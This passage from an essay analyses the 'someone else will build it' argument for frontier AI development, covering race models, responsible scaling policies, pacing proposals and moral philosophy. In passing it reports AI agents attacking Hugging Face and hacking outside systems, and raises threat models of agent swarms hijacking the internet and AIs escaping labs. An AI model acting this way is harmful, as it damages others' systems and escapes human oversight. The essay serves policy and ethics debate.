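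A crowded field also makes each developer look better. Ten developers with a 10% risk each create a total risk of 65.1%, but each adds only 3.9 percentage points. A rule that let a developer go ahead if it added less than five points would stop all three developers but none of the ten, even though the ten together create more than twice the risk.

One critic of marginal risk warns that companies can also pass such a test by taking small steps. If ten companies each take a 1% risk every month, the total risk is nearly 10% after one month and about 70% after a year. Each new step still looks small because companies compare it with what their competitors have already done.

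The same critic compares AI companies to two careless laboratories that experiment on viruses, each with a 1% chance per month of starting a pandemic. The critic says it is obvious that neither laboratory excuses the other. Marginal risk analysis leads to the same conclusion, because the second laboratory raises the monthly risk from 1% to 1.99%, almost as much as the first adds. The analysis would excuse the second laboratory only if the risks were large or overlapped for some other reason.

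### When only the leader's risk counts

Independent risks are a good model for dangers that any one system could cause on its own, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to design a weapon or an AI escaping from a laboratory. In this model, even a very careful new developer adds risk unless it changes what the others do. The comparative-risk argument can then show only that the added risk is small or worth the benefits.

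Most people who use the argument assume instead that only the leader's risk counts, as in the earlier example of a newcomer with a 25% chance of leading. If so, a careful newcomer lowers the total risk. The table compares these two models with a third, in which the systems share a flaw and tend to fail together. The table assumes that every developer is equally likely to lead and that the newcomer doesn't make anyone hurry.

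| Model | Two developers at 10% | A third joins at 10% | A careful third joins at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 19% | 27.1% | 22.2% |
| Only the leader's risk counts | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Systems fail together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The same careful company adds 3.2 percentage points of risk in the first model and removes 2 in the second. Its effect on other developers' risk can also be larger than the risk it adds directly. If a third developer with a 10% risk pushes the other two from 10% to 12%, the total is 30.3%, assuming the risks are independent. The newcomer has then added 11.3 points, compared with 8.1 if the other two had stayed at 10%.

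Someone who replied to the critic combined the models. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of making it safe enough. The first to succeed determines the outcome. The total risk is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than three points. The person called this a terrible scenario but thought that most of the harm came from having any developer at all. In their view, people who work on advanced AI don't use a small marginal risk as an excuse, because they believe they are improving the odds of a good future. The critic answered that they were objecting to marginal risk as an official standard, not to any individual's reasons.

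A developer who relies on the leader model should explain how the leader would stop everyone else's systems from causing a catastrophe. A lead of a few months isn't enough to do that. Altman would prefer that no company get far enough ahead to stop the others. In that case, careless developers' systems will keep running alongside those of careful developers, and the independent-risks model fits better.

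### Karnofsky's defence and the reply to it

Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, says a voluntary pause was never a main purpose of these policies. He wanted them to push companies to prepare precautions and to give lawmakers something to build on. He believes Anthropic's protection against people who try to trick its models into helping with biological weapons would be weaker without the old policy.

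Karnofsky's main objection to the old promise is that a company would have to stop before it could persuade anyone else of the danger. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make such weapons. More than nine months and a well-funded randomised trial later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused at that point would look deluded and encourage its competitors, and that some companies close behind would see the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

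Karnofsky also had practical reasons for changing the policy. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. The old policy implied that the company would then have to protect those models from state-backed thieves, which Karnofsky thought it could not do without stopping, perhaps for years. This put pressure on staff to conclude that no model had crossed a threshold.

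Karnofsky makes a good case against pausing automatically as soon as a company can't rule out danger, but a weaker one against setting any limit. He agrees that a unilateral pause could sometimes be right, and has written privately about when, but he doubts that he can define those cases well enough to commit Anthropic to pausing in them. Without that commitment, outsiders have to trust the company's judgement at the moment when stopping would hurt it most.

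One commenter objected that a cautious company becomes less cautious if it drops its limits to keep up with a careless rival. Suppose the cautious company's risk is 10% and its rival's is 25%. If keeping up raises the company's risk to 20%, its safety advantage shrinks from 15 percentage points to five. A marginal risk analysis that still used the 10% figure would count precautions the company had dropped.

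Others felt misled. A commenter who had followed the policy closely said Anthropic employees had repeatedly described it as a binding promise. Karnofsky answered that he had always discussed exceptions and had expected large revisions. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did break promises people had relied on and that this will make agreements between developers harder, but he thanks the company for saying so in advance.

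Williams and Freund also began with a negative view and became more positive. They prefer Anthropic's choice, which was to drop its promise openly and publish more about its risks, to two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, though Williams and Freund had already thought a real pause unlikely. It could also have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have given it a reason to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. The incentive they see in the old exception remains in the new rule, because Anthropic still benefits from a low estimate of its own share of the risk. The main improvement is that it must now publish its reasoning.

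Critics worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return, and that Anthropic mostly evaluates its own work. They also argue that if Anthropic is right that no developer can reasonably be careful alone, it should push harder for rules that apply to all of them. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers of the most capable models to test them for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose the results. These requirements would help show when the industry's risk had become high. But governments would also have to make Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations binding to solve the problem that it gives as its reason for dropping the pause.

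## Options the comparison leaves out

The comparative-risk argument covers two options, building and leaving the field to others, but a developer has more. It can promise to stop if its rivals stop, press for a law or treaty that would stop everyone, slow down for as long as its lead lasts, or help a safer rival win. Even if building is better than dropping out, it may be worse than one of these.

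People proposed slowing AI down before the companies took an interest in the idea. In December 2022 Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, published the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that people who feared a catastrophe had mostly dismissed slowing down without examining it, and noted that societies had held back other valuable technologies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

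Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone. He compares research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a good reason to doubt that researchers could have learned much from those models. But governments could have used a pause to work out inspection methods and agreements, which were still missing when he asked for them in 2026.

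### Stopping if others stop

In the formula for the tolerable-risk threshold, p is the chance that someone else builds if this developer stops. If every rival has promised to stop too, p is only the chance that one of them breaks its promise.

Suppose a developer's own risk of catastrophe is 15% and every rival's is 25%. If catastrophe is avoided, the developer's own success is worth 1, an American rival's 0.95 and a Chinese rival's 0.5. A world in which nobody builds for now is also worth 0.95. If a rival is certain to build, this developer should build too, because its own lead is worth 0.85, while an American rival's is worth only about 0.71 and a Chinese rival's even less. But it would prefer that nobody built. It therefore loses nothing by offering to stop if the others do and being refused, and it gains 0.10 if they accept and keep their word.

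The table shows how much doubt about its rivals such a developer can live with before it should leave the pause and build.

| Developer's own risk | Highest acceptable chance of cheating, American rivals | Highest acceptable chance of cheating, Chinese rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 9% |
| 15% | 42% | 17% |
| 20% | 63% | 26% |
| 25% | 84% | 35% |

The more dangerous a developer thinks its own work is, the less it needs to trust other developers before agreeing to pause. A developer that admits to a serious risk and still demands near-perfect verification must think that losing would be terrible or that waiting would have serious downsides.

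Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would probably slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival would always refuse. The objection is fair when a promise depends on every competitor, but a developer could instead promise to stop when its two or three closest rivals do, and to resume if another developer begins to catch up.

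Rivals also have to know about a pause before they can respond to it. In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Altman and Brockman write that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". They complain that they make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Anthropic postponed a training run that same autumn, and neither company made its decision depend on the other's.

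### Laws and treaties

A law can lower p further than a promise can, because it carries penalties. It can also lower q by requiring careless companies to take precautions. A law that stopped every American developer would not stop Chinese projects, so p would become the chance that one of them builds the technology during the pause. With the same illustrative numbers, a developer with a 15% risk should want a pause in America alone only if that chance is below 17%. A pause of a few months could easily meet that condition, but a ten-year pause probably could not.

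A treaty with China could lower that chance too, but each side would need to be able to check whether the other was complying. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express, uses the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 to illustrate this problem. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Amodei's model for a limit on self-improving AI is SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped missiles. Satellites can count missile launchers, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Inspectors would probably have to work inside the data centres or keep track of the chips.

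AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability appears in a given jurisdiction. The group earlier published a plan that put international coordination before serious American regulation, but now thinks it may be good to begin with American rules. One reason to start with a single country is that verification is easier there.

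### Spending a lead

A developer that is ahead can use its lead time for safety work without anyone else's agreement. This lowers its own risk, r, without changing p or q.

Suppose the developer in the example is two months ahead, and each month of safety work cuts its risk by two points. Using the whole lead lowers the risk from 15% to 11%. A third month would lower it to 9%, but a rival might overtake the developer in that month. The extra month is still worth taking if the chance of losing the lead is below about 10% when the rival is American, or 4% when it is Chinese. So a developer shouldn't treat its lead as a strict limit on how long it can wait.

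The drawback is that leads among American companies are short. A developer also gives up revenue while it waits, and the formula doesn't make up for that. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

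Assisting a rival in this way lowers q, because the rival gains staff and computing power and has one less competitor to fear. Suppose only two companies are racing, with equal chances of winning, and OpenAI's risk is 25% while the other's is 15%. If OpenAI's help left the other company's risk at 15%, OpenAI should stand aside as long as it thought the other's success at least 88% as valuable as its own. If the other company's risk fell to 10% because it no longer had to hurry, 79% would be enough.

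OpenAI's newer documents do not support this promise to stop competing. In April 2026 Altman published five principles for the company. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, he accepted that OpenAI might sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects on safety problems before going further. As the article describes them, none of the principles includes such a promise, and the fifth reserves the right to change course. In June OpenAI (2026) said these principles guide its work. The November essay calls for an industry in which many companies can succeed, which is hard to reconcile with standing aside for one of them.

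OpenAI may never have formally withdrawn the clause, but its rivals can't plan around it because OpenAI alone would decide which project was safety-conscious enough and how close it was. Someone could already argue that Anthropic qualifies, since it outranks OpenAI in the AI Safety Index. In June, Anthropic warned that AI able to build its own successors could arrive within two years, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

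### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026 Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down because AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders should confirm that they had, not that training should halt.

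He proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would let rivals trust each other's promises, and the other two steps would lower p, first among American companies and then abroad.

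The second step needs government help, because competitors who agree to limit their progress may break competition law. The New Indian Express reports that Amodei wants an exemption. He proposes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

His November sequel proposed a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit and pacing. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, and a regulator could block a model that was too dangerous. The speed limit would make companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve their future models, and an agency could make the wait much longer.

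Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which makes up for part of the delay. Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on improving capabilities, though it could still use it for safety and security work.

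Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already told investors about the training delay in its share prospectus of October 26, which mentioned a delay of "more than a month" to protect its models from theft. Tech Trenches concedes that this makes the delay more believable, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The date also means the delay was not a response to the November debate over pacing.

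### How the others answered

Altman quickly replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, and said OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Hassabis also expressed support. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. None of the men who praised Amodei's essay said how fast development should go. According to the New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's own company had phoned President Trump in August to stop a proposed industry self-regulator, which they thought would entrench the three leading companies.

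In their November essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved, and companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Capability would be measured partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

The main difference from Amodei's plan is that OpenAI relies on standards agreed between companies, whereas Amodei wants a law, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

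Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This limits the comparative-risk argument less than it seems to, because it rules out only building in a way that gives up control. A company that thought it had a 20% chance of losing control could still endorse the statement and continue building.

Trump rejected the slowdown. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. At the White House later that month, he said the contest with China would have "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. If he believes that, he has little reason to agree to a pause he can't verify completely. His adviser David Sacks made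 a better objection, that the two leading companies need nobody's permission to slow down. Each can slow down alone, but they may face the antitrust problem if they agree to do it together.

Chinese reactions were mostly hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times calling the proposal an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Fudan University had already noted that Anthropic's call in June for a slowdown came days after the company reportedly filed to sell shares. But there was some official contact, and Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline through which China and the United States could report AI incidents to each other.

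### The White House Accord

Six American companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29, 2026. Its controls and audits cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the controls into law "over time". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives most of the text.

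The accord does not limit how fast a company may develop AI or require a waiting period. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Each company chooses its own outside evaluator, who checks whether the company's controls work as intended, a narrower question than whether the company should build the model at all. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is not enforceable in court and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign.

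Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An accord without penalties would not have stopped them from dismissing those warnings. If companies keep to it, the accord may lower q among American developers, but it does not change p.

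### Whether slowing down helps China

Many American officials object that slowing down would give China the lead. Amodei partly agrees. He calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and says authoritarian states must not build the technology first, but he proposes slowing American companies while restricting China's access to chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

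A New Indian Express column finds a tension in this plan, using a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, two players may both pause, both race, or both want to pause but distrust each other, or the leader may pause while the follower sprints to catch up. The outcome depends on the size of the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about the prize. Amodei's plan assumes that China would sprint. In the model, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the follower from sprinting, but having fewer chips does not. The column says Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

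Chip controls can still give America more time for a slowdown, even if they don't make China want one. But if the model is right, evidence about dangerous incidents may do more to lower China's p than Amodei allows. The hotline might matter for this reason if each side believes the other's reports, though a government that already suspects a plot to contain it may not believe them.

Other critics say that pacing would protect the companies that propose it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could meet heavy requirements. It also notes that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Race models suggest that keeping newcomers out would lower the chance of catastrophe, but it would also leave fewer companies in control of the technology,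 making it easier for a small group to seize power.

### Whether pacing is far too little

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors leaves out the threat of serious government penalties, which is what makes supervisors effective. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Amodei's November proposal partly meets the first objection because it would give a regulator the power to block models, but the objection stands until Congress passes such a law.

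Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Dario Amodei's plan to slow frontier AI development is inadequate. He had compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and the plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when the driver should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes the 50 to 85. He calculates that if AI needs six more generations to get beyond human control, a 14-day wait for each gains only 84 days.

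Even 84 days may overstate the delay, because Häggström assumes that nothing else progresses during the wait. In practice Anthropic can keep using its previous model. If each new model makes research 50% faster, a 14-day wait delays the company by about five days, or 28 days over six generations. By the same calculation, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add up to a delay of four to six months over six generations. That is well short of the extra year or two he hoped for, though the agency could use its power to lengthen the wait.

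Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy more than to its numbers. Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the field and that a company can influence others without being first. Mowshowitz concludes that, to spread safety practices he calls "woefully inadequate", Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence. Amodei says that a company has less influence when it isn't leading, but the two disagree about whether Anthropic's practices are good enough.

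Häggström says that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. He supports SURA, which stands for Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness. In autumn 2026 the writer Scott Alexander argued against SURA, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defended it in reply.

SURA might lower p by persuading others to stop, which a quiet exit would not do. With the earlier numbers, a developer that is sure to lead and has a 15% risk should stop only if it thinks its example has at least a 58% chance of making everyone else stop. If it has only a 25% chance of leading and would otherwise lose to an American rival, a 14% chance is enough. The case for stopping alone is therefore much stronger for a company in a close race than for one far ahead, and no American company was far ahead in 2026.

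## Whether a better expected outcome makes the risk permissible

Even if all five premises hold, and building has a better expected outcome than anything else a developer could do, it doesn't follow that the developer may build. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs, although more people would survive. A developer therefore also needs a moral principle that allows it to endanger other people when doing so has the best expected outcome.

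### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams questioned such principles in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that does the most for everyone's welfare. Williams imagined George, a new chemistry PhD who can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering as a result. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist says the research will continue whether or not George takes the job. If George refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

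The case for George accepting the offer rests on the same claims as the comparative-risk argument, that someone else would do the work and would do more harm. But George would help by working slowly, whereas a frontier developer has to work about as fast as its rivals to lead.

Williams rejected the utilitarian view that George should obviously take the job. Utilitarians hold people responsible for what they fail to prevent as well as for what they do, which Williams called negative responsibility. What George should do then depends on the plans of a zealous stranger. Williams argued that if George has built his life around certain convictions, it is absurd to ask him to drop them whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would lead to a better outcome. He called that demand an attack on George's integrity.

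Williams allowed that consequences can settle the matter. In his other example, a traveller named Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but he did not think this was obvious. He added that if Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. Similarly, a developer that says its rivals have forced it to race may have good reasons for racing, but it is still choosing to race.

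The point about integrity applies better to employees than to companies. A safety researcher who dreads advanced AI, and hears that a less careful person would otherwise take the job, is in George's position. The founders of an AI company usually want to build AI already, so acting on the calculation doesn't require them to give up a deep commitment.

### When "someone else will do it" is a good excuse

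Two years later the philosopher Jonathan Glover defended judging acts by their consequences in the essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). People who offer the excuse in the title may mean that their act makes only a tiny difference, or that it makes none because someone else would do the same thing.

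Glover answered the claim about tiny differences with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they come back with moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers have lost all their lunches again. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it, which he called the principle of divisibility.

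An AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't, but its probability is a matter of degree, so we can apply the principle to the risk. In the earlier example of ten developers with independent 10% risks, the total risk was 65.1%, although each developer added only 3.9 percentage points to the risk from the other nine. If we divide the total equally, each is responsible for 6.5 points.

The principle doesn't help against someone who is replaceable. If another chemist would do exactly the same work, George's acceptance adds nothing to the harm. People often reply, "What if everyone did that?" Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thought this question had to include the facts of the case. It then asks what would happen if every chemist took such a job when an equally qualified one would otherwise take it, and the answer is that the same research would go ahead.

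Glover found it more promising to count side effects. A chemist who refuses weapons work can look for useful work that his replacement would not have chosen. He can also campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite, and may make the field slightly less respectable. A chemist who accepts and secretly works slowly has to keep deceiving people, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover also described effects that reinforce themselves, which he called spirals, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

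He admitted that side effects don't always outweigh the reasons for accepting. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job, whereas a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter enormously. The head of a frontier developer is much more like Russell than George. Even the resignation of Jacob Coxon, whom few people outside the industry knew, led two of Anthropic's team leaders to discuss the danger in public. Joseph Rotblat kept his reasons for leaving Los Alamos secret, and his departure had no such effect.

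If the premises still hold after a developer has counted all these effects, it may build, on Glover's view. He criticised people who follow a rule he took from the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that lies may come into the world but not through me. Someone in Jim's position who follows it avoids killing anyone himself, but other people die as a result. Glover wrote that we can admire a man who can't bring himself to shoot and still think he made the wrong decision.

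### The lesser evil

Many people who reject utilitarianism accept a lesser-evil justification, which allows someone to do what would normally be wrong in order to prevent something much worse. For example, a hiker caught in a blizzard may break into a locked cabin. The act must usually prevent much more harm than it does, and no less harmful option would work. A developer can be below the tolerable-risk threshold and still fail to meet these conditions, because the threshold only requires building to be slightly better than not building.

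Jim's case suggests a further limit. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (Christensen) examines governments that sell weapons to oppressive regimes on the ground that the regimes would otherwise buy them elsewhere. Philip Hammond, then British foreign secretary, gave this defence after Hong Kong police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014. Christensen notes that many people who reject utilitarianism would let Jim shoot one of the twenty villagers, but not someone from a neighbouring village whom the soldiers had no plan to kill. The justification therefore depends on both the number of lives saved and the fact that the victim would have died anyway.

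Suppose a rival is certain to build AI, with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. A developer whose own risk is 20% exposes people to less of a danger they would have faced anyway. But if the rival's success would be worth half as much as the developer's, the developer offers the better expected outcome at any risk below 65%. A developer with a 60% risk would then add 30 percentage points of danger that nobody else would have imposed. Imposing that added risk is like Jim shooting the person from the next village, and it needs a much stronger justification.

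William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams before resigning, turned conditions much like these into rules for developers in *Principles for the AGI Race* (Saunders). He defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for the world because it is better for you to win than for someone else to.

To show that racing is necessary, a developer should keep checking how close its rivals are, so that it doesn't race when none are close. It should also write down when it would stop, such as when it has a large enough lead. Stopping need not mean closing the company, because the staff could work on making existing models more reliable. Saunders also wants developers to seriously try alternatives, including negotiation that seems unlikely to succeed, because the downside of trying is small compared with that of racing.

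Saunders asks for overwhelming evidence of net benefit, reviewed by independent people. He thinks benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms are not enough, but ten times might be. If we count avoiding the rival's risk as the benefit and the developer's own risk as the harm, a developer that replaced a rival with a 25% risk would have to lower its own risk to 2.5% to reach a ratio of ten. The careful developer in the earlier example, which reduced a risk of 25% to 10%, would have a ratio of only 2.5.

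Some readers thought a tenfold margin would severely hamper even honest and responsible developers. One alternative was to require a 95% chance that the decision does more good than harm, after allowing for bias. Another was to ask how many people without a stake in the outcome had studied the decision, and how much they agreed.

### People who have not agreed

The villagers in Jim's story understand the captain's offer and beg Jim to accept it. AI developers have no such permission from the people they put at risk. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares them to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first. AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it puts eight billion people at risk, and nobody knows the probability.

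Häggström accepts that no risk can be zero. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI, and put his own at 2%. He argued that AI might save humanity from other dangers it faces. His figure is nearly 7,000 times Arthur Compton's reported limit of three in a million, but a fifth of the low end of Amodei's range of 10% to 25%.

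Häggström doesn't give his own figure for the acceptable risk, but thinks the present risk is far above it. He warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up. At 2% per release, the chance of extinction passes 50% after 35 releases. He thinks developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they release it.

Doctors need each patient's informed consent. Häggström doubts that this rule can apply to technology that affects everyone, because giving each person a veto would stop nearly all large projects. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025 he thought neither condition was met.

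Developers can also impose a risk that none of them would want, even when each calculates correctly. In Polborn's model, rivals choose how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions make a rival more likely to win, but if any rival loosens them past some unknown point, everyone dies, so the rival with the loosest restrictions sets the risk for all.

| How much an advantage matters | Chance of winning with a 10% stronger technology | Chance of catastrophe, two rivals | Chance of catastrophe, five rivals |
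|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately | 57% | 7% | 4% |
| Almost decisively | 95% | 42% | 32% |

The last two columns come from Polborn's formula for the safest outcome that players would keep to, assuming the risk rises in proportion to looseness. Unlike in Gan's model, more rivals lower the risk here, because a small advantage is less likely to beat four opponents than one.

With two rivals at 42%, neither can make the world safer by tightening its restrictions alone, because the other's would stay loose. Each can truthfully say that holding back would only help the other win. But if both tightened their restrictions equally, each would keep an even chance of winning and the risk would fall. A developer whose excuse is true only because its rival relies on the same excuse therefore has a strong reason to propose that both hold back.

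Häggström thinks "someone else will" helps to explain why companies race, but he rejects it as an excuse. He thinks combining it with commercial incentives is antisocial, like always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma.

### The reply that abstaining is also imposed

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can answer that the public never agreed to the rival's risk either. If a rival is certain to build with a 30% risk, a developer that could have taken the lead with a 20% risk leaves everyone in more danger by staying out. Glover's doubts about the moral difference between deliberately acting and deliberately failing to act support this reply.

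The reply works well when the developer lowers the risk. If it stays out, the chance of catastrophe is p × q, leaving aside what happens if somebody builds much later. A developer whose own risk is below that makes everyone safer, and most people would probably accept if it asked them. In the earlier example, a rival had an even chance of building and a 30% risk if it did, so p × q is 15%. But the threshold was 37.5%, because the rival's world was worth only half as much as the developer's and waiting also made the outcome worse. A developer with a risk between 15% and 37.5% raises the chance of catastrophe and offers people AI's benefits, or protection from the rival's rule, in return. People could reasonably refuse that exchange, so the developer most needs their consent in this range.

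Someone can sincerely prefer death to a rival's rule without having the right to act on that preference for others. Kenny writes in *The Logic of Deterrence* (2021) that a person who says "better dead than red" may be expressing only a personal preference, not a moral judgement. He would not claim the right to disbelieve someone who preferred a nuclear attack to Russian domination. A developer that builds AI because it thinks a world under its rival would be bad applies its own preference to everyone, including people who would rather live under the rival.

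### Who may make the judgement

Mostly the leaders of AI companies make this judgement now, and they stand to gain money and power if they decide to build. Saunders wants people without this conflict of interest to take part in the decision. He doesn't fully trust safety staff to make this judgement either, because people who have spent years building a system and making it safe find it hard to think critically about its dangers.

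Saunders's experience at OpenAI shaped this view. While the company was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a senior executive asked whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release a system at the highest danger level. OpenAI committed not to release such a system unless it could first reduce the risk, but the chief executive could overrule the safety group that advised on these decisions. Saunders also objected to agreements under which departing employees could lose equity worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI later took steps to withdraw them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closer to what he asks for, though it votes on only some of these decisions.

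Even a small bias can change the answer. Suppose a developer and its rival each pose a 20% risk. If the developer's leaders underestimate their own risk by five percentage points and overestimate the rival's by five, they will see a ten-point safety advantage that doesn't exist.

Resignations can make belief in the comparative-risk argument more common inside a company without changing anyone's mind. Suppose half the staff accept it and half doubt it, and each year 5% of the believers and 20% of the doubters leave. If the company replaces nobody, believers will make up 70% of those who remain after five years. Their agreement would be weak evidence that the argument is sound.

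Critics also object that the reasoning can't be proved wrong, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had stopped. A developer that builds can credit its own care if no disaster follows, and if a limited disaster does follow, it can say that a rival would have caused a worse one.

Christensen's work on arms sales offers a partial answer, which is to judge the decision by the evidence available beforehand. He argues that an official who approves a sale without checking whether it will make a difference acts wrongly, even if it turns out to make none. He also thinks officials should start by presuming that a sale will make a difference, because buyers usually choose a supplier for some advantage. AI companies tell customers and investors that their models are better than their rivals', so they can't simply assume that leaving would change nothing.

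A developer could make its reasoning testable by stating its numbers in advance. Suppose it puts its own risk at 25%, the rival's risk at 30%, the value of the rival's world at 0.5 and the value of waiting at 0.9. By the threshold formula, it should stop if it comes to think the chance of a rival building is below about 27%. Outsiders could dispute each number and check whether the developer kept its word. Amodei has not named such a figure.

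### What the public wants

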